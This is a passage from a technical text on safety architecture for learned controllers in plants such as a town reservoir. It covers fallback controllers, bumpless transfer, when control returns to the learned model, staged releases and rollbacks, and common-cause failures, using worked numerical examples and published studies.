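After a trigger has removed the learned controller from control, the equipment still needs commands. Engineers have to decide in advance where these come from, how the fallback controller starts, and when the learned controller may resume control.

### Where control goes

The system can hold the last command, send a fixed neutral command, stop the equipment, hand over to the baseline or call an operator. Suppose the model fails when the reservoir is at 2.0 m. Its last command was 220 m³/h, and the neutral command is 150, the town's average demand. If demand stays constant and nobody intervenes, the level reaches a limit after these times:

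| Destination | Pump rate (m³/h) | Demand 300 m³/h | Demand 50 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | 220 | 6 h 15 min | 7 h 20 min |
| Neutral command | 150 | 3 h 20 min | 12 h 30 min |
| Shutdown | 0 | 1 h 40 min | 10 h |
| Baseline | Follows the rule | Never | Never |

An operator has no row because one of the other commands stays in force until that person acts.

Holding the last command works well here only because that command was moderate. If the model had just stopped the pump, holding would have the same effect as a shutdown, so holding is best reserved for a single late answer. The neutral command gives the same amount of time whatever the model did last, but it only postpones the problem.

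*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Other processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised while they keep running. Water and electricity supply are closer to the aircraft, because customers' demand continues after the equipment stops. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) simulates a local grid in which a neural network controls the solar panels' voltage. The fallback is a conventional proportional controller that keeps the panels supplying power. When such a grid is cut off from the main network, its own generators have to hold the voltage, so switching one off could worsen a voltage problem.

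Shutdown may also protect against crossing only one limit of the permitted range. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated artificial pancreas whose fallback stops the insulin pump. This is the strongest available protection against low blood sugar, since the system cannot remove insulin already given, but it does not protect against high blood sugar, just as a shutdown does not help when a reservoir is nearly empty.

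### The jump when an idle controller takes over

The reservoir's on-off rule needs only the current level and pump state, so it can take over at any moment. Most industrial baselines also depend on the past. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. PID's integral term is a running total of past errors, and this total can become badly wrong while the controller is idle.

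Suppose a PI controller (PID without the derivative term) replaces the rule. At step $k$ it calculates the command $v_k$ from the error $e_k$ and the integral term $I_k$:

$$v_k = K_p\,e_k + I_k, \qquad I_{k+1} = I_k + \frac{K_p\,\Delta t}{T_i}\,e_k$$

The target level is 3.0 m, $K_p$ is 200 m³/h per metre, $T_i$ is 5 hours and $\Delta t$ is 5 minutes. Demand is steady at 150 m³/h. The model is in control and keeps the level at 2.5 m for a day, to delay raising it until electricity is cheaper. The idle PI controller calculates an error of 0.5 m at every step, but its commands don't reach the pump, so the error never shrinks. The integral term grows by 20 m³/h every hour, from 150 to 630 m³/h, which is called integral wind-up. Sala (2023) explains in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"* that an integrator is unstable if its output doesn't affect the error.

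The remedy is to make the idle controller track the active one. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on PID controllers, includes a correction term for this in the integral:

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + \frac{K_p\,\Delta t}{T_i}\,e_k + \frac{\Delta t}{T_t}\,(u_k - v_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is the command the pump actually receives. The chapter uses the term to prevent wind-up when a command exceeds the equipment's limits, but it works equally well when $u_k$ comes from another controller. Whenever the idle controller's command differs from the real one, the term pulls them together, and a shorter tracking time $T_t$ pulls harder. With $T_t$ at 30 minutes, the takeover after 24 hours changes as follows:

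| | Without tracking | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Integral term (m³/h) | 630 | 60 |
| Calculated command (m³/h) | 730 | 160 |
| Pump rate, before → after (m³/h) | 150 → 400 | 150 → 160 |
| Highest level afterwards (m) | About 4.6 | About 3.0 |

Without tracking, the fallback pushes the reservoir over its 4.5 m limit less than five hours after taking over at a safe level. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated the same effect in a heated room. When a PI controller stayed active overnight with the heating off, the room overshot its target by more than 6 K in the morning. With tracking, or with the controller disabled overnight, the overshoot was below 0.5 K.

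Engineers call a handover without such a jump a bumpless transfer, and many industrial controllers already include it. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a function that calculates backwards from the current output to the integral term that would have produced it. Another solution, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe, is the incremental form, in which the controller only corrects the previous command:

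$$u_k = u_{k-1} + K_p\left(1 + \frac{\Delta t}{T_i}\right)e_k - K_p\,e_{k-1}$$

At the handover, $u_{k-1}$ is the pump's current output, so in the example the new controller would start at 151.7 m³/h. In an experiment in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019), incremental controllers of two different types took over from each other smoothly, even while the process was still settling.

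Controllers with more internal memory need a more general method. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) runs two controllers in parallel. At the switch, it sets the incoming controller's memory so that its hypothetical past inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible.

### When a smooth start is dangerous

Tracking makes the baseline start from the model's last command, which may be what caused the fallback. Suppose the model has left the pump off, and the level has fallen to the switching level of 1.20 m at peak demand. The switching level was calculated for a baseline that commands 400 m³/h at once, but a PI controller that has been tracking the model would start at only about 36 m³/h. The town draws 300 m³/h, so the level would reach 1.0 m within half an hour.

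An emergency handover therefore has to allow a jump. At the reservoir, the decision module could start the pump at full rate when the water level triggers the handover, and use bumpless transfer when the model crashes or the handover is planned. Whoever verifies the baseline has to include these starting conditions, since a controller that is safe when freshly started may not be safe after a day of tracking.

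### Switching back and forth

If the model regains control as soon as the level is back above 1.20 m, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the model's output at peak demand is still to keep the pump off. It stops the pump, and the baseline restarts it five minutes later. The water falls for another ten minutes, then takes 45 minutes to climb back above 1.20 m, and the model stops the pump again. The pump starts once an hour, and the level stays close to its limit.

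*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out that switching between two controllers can destabilise a process that either would keep stable alone.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for leaving and returning. Thermostats work this way. As Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain, a narrower gap between the thresholds reduces the temperature swing but makes the heating switch more often. For the return of a learned controller, Damare and colleagues require a safety margin $h$ of at least

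$$h(x) \ge m\,\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

where $\eta$ is the control period and $\dot h$ the margin's current rate of change. If the margin keeps changing at that rate, it lasts at least $m$ steps. The plant must also be far enough inside its operating bounds. Damare and colleagues mention a stricter version that uses the largest possible rate. It guarantees $m$ steps without another switch, but may leave the baseline in control longer than desired.

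At the reservoir, the level can fall by at most 5 cm per step. To guarantee an hour, or 12 steps, the return level must be $1.20 + 12 \times 0.05 = 1.80$ m. The cycle at peak demand then takes 4 hours and 40 minutes instead of one hour.

Engineers can also set a dwell time, the minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, an earlier study of their delivery robot, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) set it to 12.45 seconds, the longest the fallback took to steady the robot in simulation. The robot also has to be in a safe state before the learned controller returns, because elapsed time alone doesn't prove that a plant has recovered.

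The wait was expensive. These are results from simulated runs on a square track, where the robot had to stay within 1 m of its path:

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Both, with dwell time | 0.492 | 0.708 |

On a track with sharp corners, the combination of learned controller and fallback was safe but no faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. On a gently curved track, it was about 9% faster. Jäger and colleagues attribute the lost speed to both the cautious safe region and the long dwell time, and suggest enforcing the dwell time only on average. An operator with similar results would have little reason to keep the learned controller on tracks with sharp corners.

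### Retraining the model before it returns

The strictest remedy is a latch, which keeps the model out until a person releases it. The original Simplex design worked this way, according to Phan and colleagues. Their Neural Simplex Architecture returns control automatically and uses the waiting time to retrain the model:

1. When the baseline takes over, the command that triggered the switch goes into the training data with a large penalty.
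2. While the baseline runs the plant, the neural network keeps proposing commands in shadow mode. A simulator calculates what each would have done over one step.
3. The training algorithm updates the network with these results.
4. The network regains control once a return condition holds.

In two of the three case studies, the retrained network takes back control if a simulation shows that none of its next ten or so commands would trigger another fallback. The third study, of a small rover among obstacles, uses hysteresis. At full speed, the baseline takes over when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away, and the network regains control when that distance reaches 0.81 m.

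Phan and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by running each network from 1,000 starting states without its fallback and counting the runs in which the network issued a command that would have triggered the fallback.

| Case study | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 976 | 0 |

The pancreas and pendulum results overstate the benefit of retraining, because Phan and colleagues deliberately cut the initial training short. The rover is a fairer test. About 71,000 retraining updates raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970, whereas 3 million further steps of ordinary training raised it only to 879. Retraining seems to have worked better because it concentrated on situations near the switching boundary. However, after 20,000 updates the rover's average score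 was slightly worse than at the start, even though it triggered fewer fallbacks. The rover also faced the same obstacles in training and testing, and all three studies were simulations.

Step 2 needs a simulator of the plant. Damare and colleagues found that training on the baseline's real commands and their observed effects gave similar benefits. They prefer the real data, which need no simulator. For a waterworks, the greater difficulty is that the retrained network is a new model, and ten simulated steps without a fallback are far weaker evidence than the months of testing the original went through.

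### Automatic return or a latch

Phan and colleagues argue that the return condition doesn't affect safety, because the decision module would catch the next bad command too. Their proof is sound if the decision module and baseline are perfect, but in a real plant every return gives the fallback another chance to fail. If the reservoir's pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail after an average of about six weeks if it restarts every hour, or 19 years if it restarts once a week.

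A latch also gives someone time to find the cause. The reservoir's model saves about €3,150 a year, so leaving the baseline in control from Friday evening to Monday morning costs only roughly €22. Other plants lose more, especially if their baseline can only stop the plant. The rover's baseline, for instance, avoids obstacles but doesn't head for the target.

Whether control returns to the model automatically or the fallback latches should depend on the trigger. A late answer or a brief sensor dropout is little evidence of a fault in the model, and automatic return spares an engineer dozens of pointless visits a year. A low water level is stronger evidence, since a working model should have prevented it. The waterworks could latch the fallback after any level trigger, any suspected intrusion, or the second fallback of any kind within a day. Releasing the latch should require a recorded cause.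 If "unknown" is an acceptable entry, engineers will soon release the latch without looking for the cause.

### A person as the fallback

A human operator can take over only if there is time. In the microgrid of Damare and colleagues, the switch came about three control periods, or roughly 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have left its limits. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She argues that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

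Slower plants still need more time than an alarm message suggests. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled processes by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once does so with minimal information. If the reservoir had only a human fallback, who was on site and needed half an hour, the switching level would be

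$$1.00 + 0.6\cdot\frac{5 + 30 + 10}{60} + 0.05 = 1.50\ \text{m.}$$

With an hour's drive to the site, it would be 2.10 m. The half hour is customary at shift changes and was not measured in an emergency, so a waterworks should treat it as a starting value and measure its own reaction time.

Watching the screen all day wouldn't save the operator this time. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the reservoir's pump is wearing out, the model runs it for longer, and the operator may notice the wear only when the pump can no longer keep up.

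Operators also lose skill when they stop practising. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setpoint with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, yet has to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual. She describes the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible", and warns that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills from years of manual work, which their successors won't have done. She bases her argument on older studies and industrial experience, so it can't be used to predict how fast the staff of a particular waterworks will lose their skills.

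Staffing limits the human fallback further. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five people, including holiday cover, which the model's savings could never pay for. Several sites could share an on-call engineer, but only if they fail at different times. If a network fault cuts off the models at ten reservoirs at once and the engineer needs half an hour for each, the last one waits four and a half hours. With its pump off at peak demand, that reservoir would have to start at 3.7 m or higher to stay within its limit. With an automatic baseline at every site, the engineer would only need to check each site instead of taking over in an emergency.

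### What a drill has to test

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or else giving them simulator practice. A basic simulator can teach them how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Written procedures can't cover every fault, so operators should also practise handling rare events that the trainer knows about but they don't.

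A drill at the reservoir would be more useful if it started without notice on a night shift, shortly before the morning peak, with the pump off. A drill held at ten in the morning with everyone warned shows mainly that the switch works. The unannounced drill would also remove the demand forecasts and displays that depend on the model, because a real failure may remove them too. Observers would record the time to the first correct command, the lowest water level, and whether the operator found the cause.

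The drill need not endanger the supply if it starts at a high level. A 50 cm drop from 3.5 m does no harm, but the same drop from 1.5 m would use up the whole reserve. At least one drill a year should last more than a day, so that it includes a shift change and a full cycle of demand. It should end by returning control to the model, since a bad handover back can cause the original problem again. Even ten successful drills in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the recorded times and levels are more informative than the number of passes.

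## Releasing and rolling back model versions

When a fallback ends, control normally returns to the model version that was running before it. If that version is faulty, the fallback will have to take over repeatedly until engineers replace the version. A fallback changes which controller runs the plant now, whereas a rollback changes which model version runs it afterwards. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference* similarly distinguishes fallback, which applies to a single request, from rollback, which applies to all future requests.

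Suppose the reservoir's decision module hands the pump to the baseline at 07:05 on a Tuesday. At 10:00, an engineer sees that version 8 of the model went live on Monday and reinstalls version 7, which runs in shadow until Wednesday morning and then takes control. The baseline runs the pump until then, so the rollback isn't urgent, and each day of delay costs about €9 in lost savings. Without a working fallback, the engineer would have to roll back within minutes, probably before finding the cause.

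### Releasing in stages

Web companies often send a new version only a small share of their users' requests at first, which they call a canary release. A single pump doesn't allow this. If the new version made every fifth decision, the old version would correct its mistakes in the other four, and engineers could judge neither. A utility can instead start with one canary site, or with a narrow operating envelope. An invented plan for a utility with ten similar reservoirs:

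| Stage | Entry condition | Exit condition | Automatic return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Version stored with its data and settings | A simulated year without a level violation | Version stays off the plant |
| Shadow running | Offline tests passed | 30 days with every dangerous disagreement explained, and one successful rehearsal of the rollback | Trial ends, and the old version keeps control |
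| One site, levels from 2.0 to 4.0 m | Shadow running passed, and the site's baseline tested | 30 days without a level trigger | Baseline takes over until engineers restore the old version |
| Same site, full envelope | Narrow envelope passed | 60 days without a level trigger, and costs within the agreed margin | As above |
| Other sites, three at a time | Previous sites have run for 14 days | All ten sites converted | A level trigger at one site puts every converted site on its baseline |

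The narrow envelope protects the town but also hides faults. A version that leaves the pump off too long below 2.0 m can pass the third stage, because the envelope keeps it from operating at those levels. Engineers will sensibly start with the reservoir that has the largest reserve, but this can also hide faults, because that reservoir is the least likely to have problems.

Some faults will therefore appear only after wider release, so the return paths have to stay active after the last stage. If a fault occurs on one day in 100 at each site, a single canary site has a 26% chance of revealing it in 30 days, while ten sites have a 95% chance.

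*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) tested a staged upgrade process on simulated robots over six rounds and 15 random seeds. Immediate replacement achieved 72.9% task success, but unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The staged process achieved 67.4% and activated no unsafe version. Shadow running exposed 40% of the regressions, which tests in isolation had missed.

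Rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a version deteriorated after activation. Qin and colleagues make recoverability a condition of release, so engineers have to check beforehand that rollback, fallback and safe interruption still work with the new version. At the reservoir, version 8 might convert the stored demand history to a format that version 7 can't read, and the rollback would then fail even though the old weights were intact.

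### Approving a controller from simulations

After offline testing, engineers have to decide from simulations alone whether a controller may move to the next stage. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes: deploy, reject or abstain. If the outcome is to abstain, a conventional controller runs the process.

The operator first defines a "deployment contract", which specifies the conditions the controller has to handle (70% ordinary and 30% stressful in the experiments), the highest acceptable failure probability $\epsilon$ (5%), the tolerated risk of a wrong approval $\alpha$ (10%) and the fallback controller. Each simulated run gets a score based on broken limits, the worst outcomes and recovery time, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A search algorithm concentrates the runs near the boundary between success and failure, especially in conditions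 that are likely under the contract. A neural network then uses the results to estimate the risk $\hat p$ that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of contract conditions.

The estimate may be too low, so Jang and colleagues calibrate it on $n = 500$ other controllers, which they have labelled as safe ($y = 0$) or unsafe ($y = 1$) in fresh simulations. The error for each is $s = \max(0,\ y - \hat p)$, which counts only underestimated risks. As with the conformal margins described earlier, $q$ comes from ranking these errors, and here it is the 451st smallest. The decision is

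$$\begin{cases}\text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat p + q \le \epsilon\\ \text{reject} & \text{if } \hat p > \epsilon\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.02$, the rule deploys a controller with an estimated risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.08.

An unsafe controller that the rule approves has $y = 1$ and $\hat p \le \epsilon - q$, so its error is at least $1 - \epsilon + q$, which is greater than $q$. If the new controller is exchangeable with the 500 others, the chance of an error greater than $q$ is at most $\alpha$, so the probability that a controller is unsafe and still is approved is at most 10%.

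This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. If an operator approved only 20% of controllers under the rule, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If fewer than 10% of all controllers were unsafe to begin with, the operator could approve every one and still satisfy the bound.

The proof also requires that the calibration simulations are separate from the search and from the network's training, that the network stays fixed, and that $\epsilon$ is below 50%. Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. Training ten controllers and submitting the best one violates it, and so does a training process that changes over time. Jang and colleagues produced their calibration controllers from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds. A waterworks would need a simulator in which it could train hundreds of controllers solely for calibration.

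In simulations of papermaking and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the controllers the rule approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The rule reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers, using about 152 simulated runs for each boundary search. Without the option to abstain, the share of wrong approvals rose to 16.4%. The share also rose when real conditions departed from the contract, to 7.2% for a 10% departure and 19.4% for a 30% departure. Rolling recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

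These results are good for a first gate, but one unsafe controller in 23 approvals is too many for a town's water supply. Jang and colleagues recommend also running controllers in shadow mode and checking the simulator.

### Numerical gates in the BALLAST proposal

*BALLAST* proposes numerical gates for a staged release on a live plant. They apply to its network security mechanism rather than a controller that runs pumps, but the release problem is similar.

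| Phase | Settings | Condition for moving on | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 14 days | No address changes | Prediction error below 0.1 for seven consecutive days | Not applicable |
| Conservative, 14 days | Doubled safety margin, at least 240 seconds between changes | No violation in 5,000 change cycles | Return to fixed addresses, and an operator alert |
| Full operation, after a 28-day burn-in | Normal margin, 120 to 600 seconds between changes | None | Not specified |

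The rollback rule in the second phase is good because a single violation triggers a rollback, which restores the fixed addresses, a simple state that the plant has used for years. For a learned controller, the equivalent is its baseline.

The numbers are less consistent. Fourteen days contain 5,040 intervals of 240 seconds, so the mechanism would have to change addresses at almost the maximum rate throughout. Its safety check blocked about 10% of proposed changes at the end of training. At that rate, the phase would take about fifteen and a half days if blocked changes don't count. A nearly constant interval would also make the changes predictable to the attackers the mechanism is meant to confuse.

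By the rule of three, 5,000 cycles without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.06%. The mechanism made 22.5 changes an hour in the emulation, and at that frequency there would be up to 118 violations a year. The 5,000 cycles are also run with a doubled margin, so the normal margin goes into service without being tested separately on the plant. The protocol is still a proposal, and the team expects its first results from industrial hardware in early 2027.

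### Triggers for a whole version

The alarms that start a fallback respond to the current state of the plant. Engineers can also base a rollback on counts over days or weeks, which reveal a version that is slightly worse than the last. Suppose version 7 needed two filter corrections a month, and engineers decide to roll back version 8 if it needs four in one calendar week. A version that needs two a day would reach four in about two days. If corrections are independent, a version with version 7's correction rate would be rolled back needlessly only about once in 14 years. But a version that needs four corrections a month, twice version 7's rate, would run for an average of 66 weeks before being rolled back.

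The timing of a decline helps to explain it. If corrections increase on the day of a release, the new version is the likely cause. If they increase slowly under a version that hasn't changed, the plant has probably changed, and an older version would do no better.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, build such distinctions into an automatic procedure for models that make predictions from data streams. A retrained version first answers 20% of requests and then all of them, while the old version keeps running in shadow. The software withdraws the new version if it is less accurate than the old one by a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the commonest answer, or if the input data are corrupted. It also withdraws the version if the correct answers arrive too late for a comparison. For promotion, the new version needs

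$$z = \frac{w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{w_{\text{new}} + w_{\text{old}}}} \ge 1$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ count the cases that only the new or only the old version got right. A score of 15 to 10 is just enough. About one in six new versions that were no better than the old one would also pass this test by luck.

Retraining stops for a short period after a rollback for poor accuracy, except in emergencies. If the rollback was for corrupted data, retraining stops even in emergencies, because a model retrained on those data would learn the fault.

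The procedure had mixed results on 13 data streams. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary stages improved the net result on 11 of them. On the stream designed to demonstrate the value of rollback after data corruption, the procedure did worse than policies that simply retrained. But the scoring counts every wrong prediction equally, so preventing a rare disaster, the main reason to have canary stages at a waterworks, improves the score only a little. The delay matters both in these tests and at a waterworks. With its default settings, the procedure promotes a model about 6,390 observations after a change begins, which would be about 22 days at one reservoir decision every five minutes.

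Rollback triggers can also fail to respond. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a test on robot software with twelve deliberately damaged versions, three in each of four runs. One arrangement tested versions before release, while the other released every version and restored its predecessor if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three iterations. In one of the four runs, the second arrangement never detected the damage. The test before release rejected all twelve versions, but the damage had been calibrated to ensure this. The more reliable advantage of testing before release is that it can stop a bad version before the plant is exposed to it.

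### What engineers have to restore together

A model's weights are only part of what determines its commands. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating code, data processing and model as a single unit of rollback, with a record of everything each released configuration depends on. Restoring only the weights of version 7 at the reservoir could go wrong in several ways:

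| Part left over from version 8 | Possible effect on version 7 |
|---|---|
| Input processing | The level arrives in centimetres instead of metres, so the reservoir always looks full and the pump stays off |
| Command limits | The model may stop the pump at 1.3 m, although engineers tested it only down to 1.5 m |
| Alarm thresholds | Uncertainty scores are on a different scale, so the fallback starts constantly or never |
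| Controller state | Version 7 misreads the memory that version 8 built up |

The controller state needs different treatment from the rest, because a copy saved when version 7 last ran reflects reservoir conditions from weeks ago. Engineers should restore the old format and then rebuild the contents from recent measurements, for instance by running version 7 in shadow for a day.

A rollback should not change limits that depend on the plant's equipment. For example, engineers may have raised the switching level because a worn pump now starts more slowly. Restoring every old setting would remove the extra reserve this provides. The release record therefore has to separate settings that depend on the model from those that depend on the equipment.

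### Finding the last good version

When engineers release one version a quarter, they have months of records on the previous one. BCOOLER, the cooling controller described earlier, retrained every day. At the reservoir, a version used for one day makes 288 decisions, and if all of them are correct, that shows only that its error rate is probably below about 1%. If engineers find a problem after three weeks of daily retraining, they have 21 versions to choose from, each with one day of evidence.

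Comparing each version only with recent ones can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose each version performs 5% worse than the one before. Under the rule in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, the new version is always about 10% below the median of the last three, so the drop never reaches the 15% trigger. After ten versions, performance has fallen by 40%. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing each version with a frozen reference.

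Bad training data can spoil a whole series of versions. If a flow meter has read 10% too low since 3 March and a technician notices on 20 March, every version trained in between is suspect, however well it seemed to perform. Engineers need to know which data each version was trained on and exclude the bad records before retraining. An attacker could also falsify the records. In a *BALLAST* test with 10% of the training records poisoned, the retrained network approved an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials. With an independent check of the plant's physics active, the figure was 12.1%.

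Engineers can define the last good version as the latest one to have completed every release stage. They can freeze and store it, whatever the daily retraining produces afterwards. Since the stages take months, this version will often be old. If a new housing estate has since raised peak demand from 300 to 350 m³ an hour, the stored version may start refilling too late.

The utility can keep the frozen version running in shadow beside the current one to check, at least, whether the frozen version still accepts the inputs and proposes sensible commands. If the plant has changed a lot, returning to the baseline is safer, provided engineers have kept it up to date. SE-ML recommends testing and versioning fallbacks the same way as the main model.

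### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, which sells the Falcon security program for customers' computers, released one of the most disruptive software updates of recent years, though the incident involved no AI failure. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a configuration update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, as part of regular operations. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main technical fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

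A checking program should have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update but had a bug of its own. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as saying it had also relied on tests from March and on earlier successful releases of the same type. Neither could reveal a fault in the new file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million, and the fault would have been obvious almost at once. The company later promised to stagger deployment.

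The company soon withdrew the update, but a computer that crashes at every startup may not run long enough to download a correction, and someone then has to repair it in person. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the share of Windows installations back online at over 97% on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the release.

A waterworks has the same weakness if it sends its rollback command to the computer that runs the model, because version 8 may have crashed that computer. The stored version and the program that restores it should be on a separate machine at the site, and engineers should rehearse the rollback with the model's computer switched off and the internet connection down. CrowdStrike's faulty file contained configuration data, so a new table of limits or thresholds should go through the same release stages as new weights.

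Engineers also have to check that a rollback has put the old version back in control. *BALLAST* cites measurements on six commercial network switches, three of which confirmed new rules before applying them, in extreme cases 22 seconds or even minutes before. After a rollback, the decision module should therefore read the version number attached to each new command and keep the baseline in control until that number matches the restored version.

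## Failures that disable the model and its fallback together

Engineers can take their time over a rollback because the baseline runs the pump in the meantime, but only if whatever disabled the model has left the baseline working. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates a common-cause failure into a root cause, the reason one component failed, and a coupling factor, the reason the other failed too. For example, two pressure sensors may both fail because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share, or because someone has miscalibrated both. Rausand advises looking for similarities between components, such as shared software, location, staff or procedures.

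The failures can occur at different times. Damp air may disable one gas detector long before it disables another in the same room. So if one level sensor at a reservoir corrodes, engineers should inspect the second one that day.

### The beta factor

The most common model of such failures divides a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part $\lambda_I$ and a shared part $\lambda_c$. The beta factor is the shared fraction:

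$$\beta = \frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_c$$

If each of two controllers fails with probability $p$ over some period, the probability that both fail is approximately

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 5\%$, this is $0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059$. Independent controllers would both fail with a probability of only 0.0001. The table also includes a third controller that has the same failure probability and shares the same causes:

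| Beta factor | Two controllers fail | Three controllers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00010 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 0.00050 |
| 15% | 0.00157 | 0.00150 |

At 5%, a third controller removes only about 15% of the remaining risk. The model is somewhat too pessimistic here because it assumes a shared cause always disables every component. Rausand lists this among its limitations.

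The safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating beta. According to Rausand, it gives 0.5 to 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and 1 to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest higher values of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an earlier handbook gave 5 to 7%. For process transmitters, which include level sensors, the value rose from 6% to 15%. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

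These factors apply to similar components, such as two valves of the same type. A neural network and an on-off rule have little design in common, but they may share a sensor, a network and a power supply. Engineers do better to list the shared parts and give each its own failure probability. If both controllers read a level sensor that fails with probability 0.002, that sensor alone makes a joint failure over three times as likely as the 0.00059 calculated above. At the reservoir, the list might be:

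| Shared part | How one fault disables both controllers | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | It sticks at 3.0 m, and both leave the pump off | A second sensor of another type, with its own connection |
| Network | A failed switch cuts both off from the pump | A direct cable from the baseline to the pump |
| Power supply | Both computers lose power | A battery for the baseline and its sensor |
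| Computer | A bad update crashes both programs | A small separate controller for the baseline |
| Plant data | Both expect 400 m³/h from a worn pump that delivers 280 | Regular measurement of the pump's output |
| Technician | The same person miscalibrates both sensors | Different people and different days |

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Separate computers don't help if both run programs with the same mistake. Engineers have long hoped to avoid this by having different people write each program, an approach called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

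Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs, and any deviation from a heavily tested reference program counted as a failure.

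The versions were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one version failed. Given the failure rates of the individual versions, independence would predict about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the count $K$ with the number expected from $n$ tests, where $P$ is the probability under independence that at least two versions fail on a given input:

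$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. At a waterworks, a burst main may be a hard case of this kind, missing from both the engineer's rule and the model's training data.

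Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small. They also cited a study at their own university, UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had not tested independence or published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected independence. Its development method was close to the one preferred by critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment, one of whom was on the NASA team.

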